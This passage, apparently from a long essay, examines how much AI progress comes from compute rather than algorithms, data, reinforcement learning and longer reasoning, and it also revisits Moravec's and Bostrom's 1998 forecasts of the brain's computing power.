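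The study also did no experiments on training text. Better text could explain much of the remaining 6.5-fold difference between 3,360 and 22,000, and its benefit could also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering out bad text helped small training runs but harmed large enough ones.

Reinforcement learning falls outside the study's period. Forethought expects it to be scale-dependent, because a model that almost never solves a task produces almost no successes to reinforce. But no one has measured how the gain changes with compute. Ho pointed out that AI models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't explain that, and he thought better data was a more likely cause.

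### Mixture of experts

The study treats a popular design, the *mixture of experts*, as a constant twofold gain, but other research suggests that this is wrong. In an ordinary, or *dense*, Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture of experts replaces the largest part of a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a small additional network, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters without using more compute per token.

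Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute along a power law. At 10²² FLOP it should be more than sevenfold for a good design. To test this, they built a model with 17.5 billion parameters that uses only 0.85 billion for each token, and trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens:

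6 × 0.85 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

6 × 6.1 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated an even larger gain, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. Their own runs used less than about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the second figure has the same weakness as the LSTM extrapolation. Earlier studies had found that the advantage shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attributed this to two choices. The earlier researchers had trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, which left the large ones undertrained, and had made each expert as big as the part of the layer it replaced, although many small experts work better.

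The advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models can disappear at very small scales. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, compared designs in more than 2,000 training runs. Even badly configured mixtures of experts often beat dense models when they used 50 million or more parameters per token, but every configuration lost at 10 or 20 million. Training these small models on 5 to 20 times more text, which takes more compute, brought their results close to those of the models using 50 million. Most of the models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* were in the range where mixtures of experts seem to offer no benefit.

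The two lines may not have different slopes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same exponents as for dense models when one counts only the parameters in use, and concludes that adding experts can mainly shift the line. But if the gain at 10²² FLOP is 7 instead of 2, the total for 2023 rises from 3,360 to roughly 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%, which would strengthen the study's main conclusion.

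DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, used 2.8 million chip-hours in its final training run, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits better algorithms for this efficiency, but notes that the most effective ones work best at scale. DeepSeek had far less compute than Meta but enough for these methods to pay off, so its efficiency does not prove that clever methods can replace compute, although many people took it that way.

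### Compute spent on finding better methods

Someone also has to discover that a method works. Most of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs, Epoch AI estimated. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai show the same pattern, with final runs taking only a small share of such spending, according to Epoch AI. (The share in FLOP may be less lopsided, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone fixes a bug.)

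Scale-dependent algorithms help explain why developers need so many large experiments. Suppose that a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but that its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The new method matches the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP and is 16 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A university group that can afford only runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP would drop the idea. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas do the opposite, looking good at small scale but not at large scale.

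More compute can also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought argues that with the largest runs of 2026, a good Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000 and even a badly built one might beat it by a factor of 100, so researchers could hardly have missed the Transformer for long. In 2017 the margin was smaller, and it took more skill to tell a better design from a well-tuned old one.

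Researchers still had to propose ideas, but they needed compute to find out which ones were good. Ho thinks researchers could have thought of training models to reason while the largest models were still small, and that some such ideas did appear early. But trying them on GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time, because they needed a much larger model to show any benefit.

### Methods that suit the chips

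Hardware influences which methods researchers choose and how far they can scale them. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term *hardware lottery* to describe when an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are an example, because graphics chips developed for video games happened to suit them very well.

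The Transformer had a similar advantage over the LSTM. An LSTM can't process a token until it has its summary of the previous one, so much of a modern chip sits idle. During training, a Transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once. This parallelism doesn't reduce the number of operations, so its benefit isn't included in the 7.9-fold or 77-fold gains, which count only FLOP. The Transformer's lead is probably larger when measured in hours or dollars.

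Fewer operations don't always mean a cheaper run, either. In a mixture of experts, chips may have to send each token to the chip that holds the right expert, which takes time. According to *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), existing scaling laws for these models don't account for how efficiently hardware can run a given design. Developers usually use a scaling law to choose the size of the model and the amount of text, and only then adapt the design to their chips. A sevenfold reduction in FLOP could therefore cut the cost by much less than sevenfold.

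The hardware lottery is hard to test because it concerns methods that few people developed. An approach suited to different chips might have done as well as the Transformer with the same years of work and investment. If the available chips partly determined which ideas succeeded, those successes aren't independent evidence of what ideas can do without compute.

### The contribution of researchers

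Economists have a standard way to describe output that needs both equipment and people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied it to AI research:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *Y* is the output of research, *K* the stock of computing power, *L* the number of researchers and *A* their productivity. The exponents come from US industry accounts. In research and development services, about 80% of the value that companies add goes to employees' pay. In a competitive market, each input's share of income equals its exponent, so the exponent is 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for computing power.

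With these exponents, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%. But computing power doubled about every two years, or 32-fold in a decade, which is enough to double output (32^0.2 = 2). That fits the number of AI papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years. To get the same effect from people alone, the field would have needed 2.4 times as many researchers each decade. Douglas and Verstyuk concluded that cheaper computing had been the main driver of progress, but that most accounts of AI understate the researchers' contribution.

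Papers and patents are a poor measure of what AI systems can do, and the researchers' index of benchmark results grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggested that this difference is partly because they assumed AI always received the same fraction of all computing power. Nvidia's revenue rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022, so AI's fraction has probably grown a lot.

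The exponent of 0.2 may also be out of date, because it describes an industry that spends most of its money on people. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Although much of that pays for serving customers, salaries must be far below 80% of what the company spends on research and chips together. By the same economic reasoning, the exponent on compute would be larger for such a company.

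In the formula, adding researchers can also make up for any shortage of computing power. For example, half the computing power with 19% more researchers gives the same output. This is doubtful for large shortages because some algorithms are much more useful at larger scales. If a laboratory can only train models with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer will reduce the computing power it needs by a factor of about 8. However many researchers it employs, it may never find out that the same design gives laboratories with more computing power a reduction by a factor of 1,000.

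## Data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 have nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 models of 2023, but they do far better on tests. In an essay, the researcher Beren Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the training data. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", by which they mean everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks that data accounts for much of what they credit to algorithms, and that they should treat it as a third cause.

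Developers have also found ways to improve a model after pretraining. Since late 2024 they have made models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning and by letting the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. At first these methods took very little extra training compute.

### Better training text

Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages with little filtering. Developers filter web text by removing spam, duplicates and badly extracted pages, often using a small model to score each page. Training uses as much computation on a token of spam as on a token of a mathematical proof. If only one token in four helps with a given test, removing the other three could cut the compute needed by up to a factor of four. But strict filtering leaves less text, so a very large training run may need some pages that a smaller run could leave out.

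Qwen3's training data also included a great deal of *synthetic* text, which other models had written, such as mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions. Microsoft's small Phi models were also trained partly on synthetic text. One of them, phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters, about an eighteenth as many as Llama 2-70B, which came out nine months earlier. Epoch AI gives phi-3-mini 117.0 points (confidence interval 108 to 121) and Llama 2-70B 113.6 (106 to 118) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Because the intervals overlap, it is safer to treat the two models as about equal than to rank phi-3-mini higher.

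Part of the improvement comes from training on text that resembles the tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam better than Qwen3, but nobody tests for this. Most users would happily give up such answers for better performance on the tested tasks. Still, the compute-equivalent gain from better data depends heavily on the test used to measure it.

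Developers also pay people to produce data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire experts to write questions and worked answers, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it comes from large AI developers. Other suppliers build close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, where models can practise tasks. Millidge compares this to old expert systems, whose builders wrote specialists' knowledge directly into code. The practice is more consistent with Brooks's view that human insight had moved to other parts of the work than with Sutton's advice to stop building such knowledge into AI systems.

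Millidge describes his argument as "just vibes", based on experience in the field. He suggests testing it by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute in all four cases. Even this experiment might not produce a single figure for how much of the progress came from data, since newer designs could make better use of newer data.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but isn't sure the numbers support it. When his team divided up past progress, most of it seemed to come from models needing less text rather than fewer parameters, as one would expect if the text had improved. But small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on other models' outputs, and still found very fast progress.

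### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Ordinary pretraining shows a model only the token that came next in the text, such as "tea" after "a cup of". A teacher can supply a probability for every token, say 50% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and 5% for "water". The student then learns from a single example that "coffee" would also have made sense.

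In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model with BERT as its teacher, combining three losses. These measured how well the student predicted the text, how closely its probabilities matched the teacher's, and how closely its internal numbers matched the teacher's. The student was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster. Training it took about 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

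Synthetic text can hide even more computation. Suppose that a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Using the rules of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for inference and 6 for training:

writing the text: 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

training the small model: 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

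Generating the text with the large model takes almost 17 times as much compute as training the small model on it, even without counting the compute used to train the large model. Estimates of training compute normally include only the small model's training, which makes the small model look very efficient. Epoch AI points out that this inflates estimates of software progress. Some of the gain attributed to better data comes from compute used on a different model.

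Distillation also makes it hard to judge whether a very large training run was worthwhile. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. If so, some of the benefit of GPT-4.5's large run would appear in the score of o3, a smaller model.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers. In their standard setup, each step went roughly as follows:

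1. The model received 48 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution per attempt.
2. A program scored each attempt. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. For each problem, the program subtracted the average reward from the reward of each attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, the average was 0.25, so each correct attempt got +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
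4. Gradient descent made the tokens in the attempts with positive values more likely and those in the attempts with negative values less likely, within limits that kept any single change small.
5. The updated model wrote new attempts.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every value in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A network with random parameters would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that succeeds at least occasionally. Millidge therefore attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, which made pretrained models good enough to start from.

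The reward depends on the answer, not on how the model reaches it. A language model performs about the same amount of computation for every token, so it can put more computation into a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Attempts in which the model works out intermediate results, checks them and starts again after a mistake are more often right, so training makes such attempts more common. The reasoning can grow so long that training becomes unstable. Khatri and colleagues cut off overlong attempts by inserting an instruction to finish.

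Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. If it only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably, pretraining deserves much of the credit. One test is to let the model try each problem many times. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but often lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The original model could already solve those problems if it tried often enough.

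BoxNet, a task on which the original model rarely succeeded, gave the opposite result. Training one of the models on mathematics raised its success on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also compared this model's approaches to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses took an approach that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches may have been rare before training rather than new, since there were only 16 attempts to compare.

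Chess is useful for studying the effects of reinforcement learning because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already tended to choose. On hard ones, it could make the models choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves.

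### How much reasoning models gained

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason in this way, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute OpenAI would have needed to get the same improvement without reasoning. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of test score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute, since GPT-4o is probably the model o1 was based on.

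On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. It was around 10 on both MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. All these figures rely on little data and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

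About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models did hardly any better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. A correct sum is easier to reward than a good story, which may explain some of the difference.

The models also generate much more text for each answer, so a tenfold gain doesn't mean that they need a tenth as much computation overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extended thinking.

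In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the same two models at equal output length and found only a modest improvement from the training itself. Reasoning about 30 times as long produced the larger improvement. Epoch AI's even split counts the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes without extended thinking as a benefit of training, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Training was still necessary for both improvements because it taught the model to use the extra length.

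### Spending more compute on each answer

Inference compute gives developers a second way to turn computation into better results. A chart that OpenAI published with o1 shows accuracy on AIME against the compute used at inference. According to Ord, the points lie on a fairly straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% as compute grows 100-fold:

| Inference compute per problem | Accuracy on AIME |
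|---|---|
| 1 | about 20% |
| 10 times as much | about 50% |
| 100 times as much | about 80% |

The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord found similar slopes for a Claude model and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Other models and tests gave worse results.

Inference compute has to grow more than training compute to produce the same improvement. Ord cites two studies in which matching a 100-fold increase in training compute took about 1,000 times as much inference compute. But users can pay for inference compute only when they need it, buying 100 times as much for one difficult problem, whereas a developer would have to train a new model to use more training compute. The developer pays for training once, while longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses it.

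The extra cost of longer reasoning falls over time. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% right in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The price fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more.

Models with equal scores can therefore use very different amounts of inference. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53 on its intelligence index. Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Without knowing how many parameters each model uses per token, we can't tell which used more FLOP.

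### Whether reinforcement learning has a scaling law

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues looked for an equally regular pattern in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, and fitted this formula:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed on problems not used in training, *R*₀ is that share at the start, and *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a tenth of *C*mid brings 9% of the possible gain, *C*mid brings 50%, and ten times *C*mid brings 91%.

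The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, a level the old setting would not have reached with any amount of compute. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot, as with the scale-dependent algorithms in pretraining.

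A stronger pretrained model also gains more from reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in the same experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues tested this with 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

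Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied reinforcement learning without language models in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were hard to predict, so the researchers compared agents on the same levels and calculated Elo ratings from which one scored higher. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would beat the other in about four comparisons out of five.

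| Study | Tasks | Fitted curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Mathematics | S-shaped, with a ceiling | Accurate to twice the compute used for the fit |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics, coding, planning | S-shaped, or a straight line against the logarithm of compute | Reliable to almost twice the compute in mathematics, less so elsewhere |
| Shen and colleagues | Chess puzzles | Straight line against the logarithm of compute | Slope depends on pretraining |
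| Zheng and colleagues | Two video games | Elo rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute | Accurate to 100 times the compute |

These laws cover narrower ranges than those for pretraining, and even the shape of the curve is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues could hardly tell the S-shaped curve from the straight line within the range they had fitted. When they extended the training, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and coding began to level off. Zheng and colleagues found that in Craftax the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew. They argue that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks.

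Ord thinks the returns to reinforcement learning compute are very poor, even where they are predictable. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more of this compute raised AIME accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. The slope was half that for inference compute, and a later chart for o3 gave a similar slope for reinforcement learning.

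Developers could afford such increases because they started so low. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If pretraining stays the same, the cost of another tenfold increase depends on where the developer starts:

| Reinforcement learning compute, compared with pretraining | Growth in total training compute from the next tenfold increase |
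|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| Equal | 5.5 times |
| 10 times as much | 9.2 times |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third row. In late 2025, Ord expected cheap increases in reinforcement learning to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, and then little more.

Epoch AI replied that this estimate relies on a few points from charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly removed. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which used far less compute than o1 or o3, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Epoch AI doesn't dispute that costs rise quickly once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

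### Training compute and the best recent models

GPT-5 (August 2025) probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025), but it scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough example to explain the choice to use less compute. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new reasoning methods, a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain could reach the same performance after the same $2 million of further training.

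OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too many experiments and too much time when Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5. OpenAI was also short of chips. It had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them for months.

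Counting only the final training run understates the role of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute, including experiments, than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 is not an isolated case. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Its scores for Meta's models, which Meta trained in the same way at different sizes, give an estimate of how much that should have helped. Between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 15 points. Among the Llama 3.1 models, it added about 8. At those rates, three times GPT-4's compute should have added 4 to 7 points. OpenAI's o3 used less compute than that but scored 21 points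 more than GPT-4. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, which is too little to explain the difference.

Models released in the same week can differ just as much. Grok 4 used about 170 times as much training compute as Kimi K2. The Llama results would predict a lead of 18 to 33 points for Grok 4, but its actual lead was 6. xAI may have used its compute badly, and Moonshot may have benefited from text that larger models had written.

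The best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability: the index itself, a collection of mathematics tests, and the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted these three measures best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

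The timing of the speed-up doesn't show what caused it, because developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the length of reasoning within a few months of one another. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, placed the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The three measures that sped up also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers.

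Total training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so its growth can't explain why progress sped up in 2024. Compute for training after pretraining grew much faster, by as much as tenfold every four months according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. The acceleration is therefore evidence against the idea that progress simply follows the size of the training run, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that progress depends on compute, including compute for reinforcement learning, inference and experiments.

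Gemini 4 Argon looks more like the older pattern. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 the company's largest pretraining run yet, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report. In October 2026 the company published an index of 92 tests, and Argon scored above its trend. The company attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up research, according to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

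This is a developer's account of its own model, and it doesn't separate a larger training run from other uses of the money. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized a different factor, saying that AI models helping to build their successors were driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released three more versions of Gemini by then, so the two statements may partly refer to different models.

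The evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5 models is less direct. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the low-compute gains from reinforcement learning would run out. Grok 4 is still at the top of Epoch AI's list of known training runs. The newer models may have used less compute than Grok 4, or Epoch AI may not have enough information to estimate how much they used.

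Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and Grok 4 147. In the fourteen months between Grok 4 and Astra, training compute would have grown about 6.5-fold at the usual rate. If Astra used 6.5 times as much training compute as Grok 4, the Llama results suggest that the increase would account for 7 to 12 of the 19 points between them.

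## Whether matching the brain's computing power brings human-level ability

The human brain is the obvious yardstick for how much computing power human-level AI would need. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had long worked on robot vision, estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s, and enough time has passed to compare that forecast with what happened.

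### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. Robot programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so doing the retina's work takes

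1 million detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

or 1,000 *MIPS* (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs could do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

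Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brainpower at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check is weak. It also depends on the software, since Stockfish could have matched Kasparov with roughly 100 MIPS, a thirty-thousandth of Deep Blue's power.

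The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain estimate, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do, so human-level AI would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. He did not expect the AI to arrive as soon as the hardware was ready. In Carlo Bertocchini's *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he predicted sufficient computing power in about 2025 and humanlike robots in 40 years, or in less than 30 if "vigorous young developers" took up the work.

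### Whether faster machines set the pace

Moravec also claimed that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers were still using machines of about 1 MIPS. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), their budgets had shrunk as fast as computing became cheaper, as they moved from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to form a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

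The economist Robin Hanson (1998) was unconvinced, and in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* he asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the best computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that it had also stayed at 1 MIPS. Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because of the computation required. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for progress on such problems to follow hardware.

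Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had enough money for a real supercomputer, and that the special machines some laboratories got were hard to use. He had tried for months to run a robot program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer gave him 20. Giving the equipment of 99% of laboratories to the other 1% would have increased the computing power of that 1% 100-fold, equal to only about seven years of hardware progress. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines, but he maintained that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI."

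He then wrote down a simple model. A field spends about $200 million a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS:

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which AI becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Each row assumes that the remaining researchers can still make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec doubted that ten people could, because discovery takes a lot of trial and error and some luck. Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without a formula for how many successful trials a given number of people and machines would produce. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

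I think it's fair to say that Hanson won this exchange, since Moravec's own model makes researchers a second bottleneck.

The argument had moved from whether hardware determines the pace of progress to how people and machines combine, which Douglas and Verstyuk later tried to describe with a formula.

### Bostrom's dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast in the same year. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's *synapses*, the connections through which neurons signal to one another:

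10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

If computing speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputer would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Leading AI laboratories would have similar machines within another ten years. For the software, Bostrom expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's basic learning principles by about 2012. He did not expect much from backpropagation, which he thought worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly.

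In a postscript added in October 2005, Bostrom noted that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In another, added in March 2008, he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superhuman AI by 2033, and put the probability of that happening at less than 50%.

### When computers passed the estimates

Moravec measured computing power in instructions per second, while supercomputer rankings use FLOP/s, but the two measures are close enough to compare here. He estimated that the best machines of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, or a few times 10¹² instructions per second, and ASCI Red reached 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. An error of a factor of 3 would shift a date estimated from these figures by about two years.

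IBM's BlueGene/L, at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, passed 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) FLOP/s between November 2004 and June 2005, when its speed rose from 70.7 trillion to 136.8 trillion FLOP/s, according to Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005). TOP500's *November 2005* list has it at 280.6 trillion. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described it as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain.

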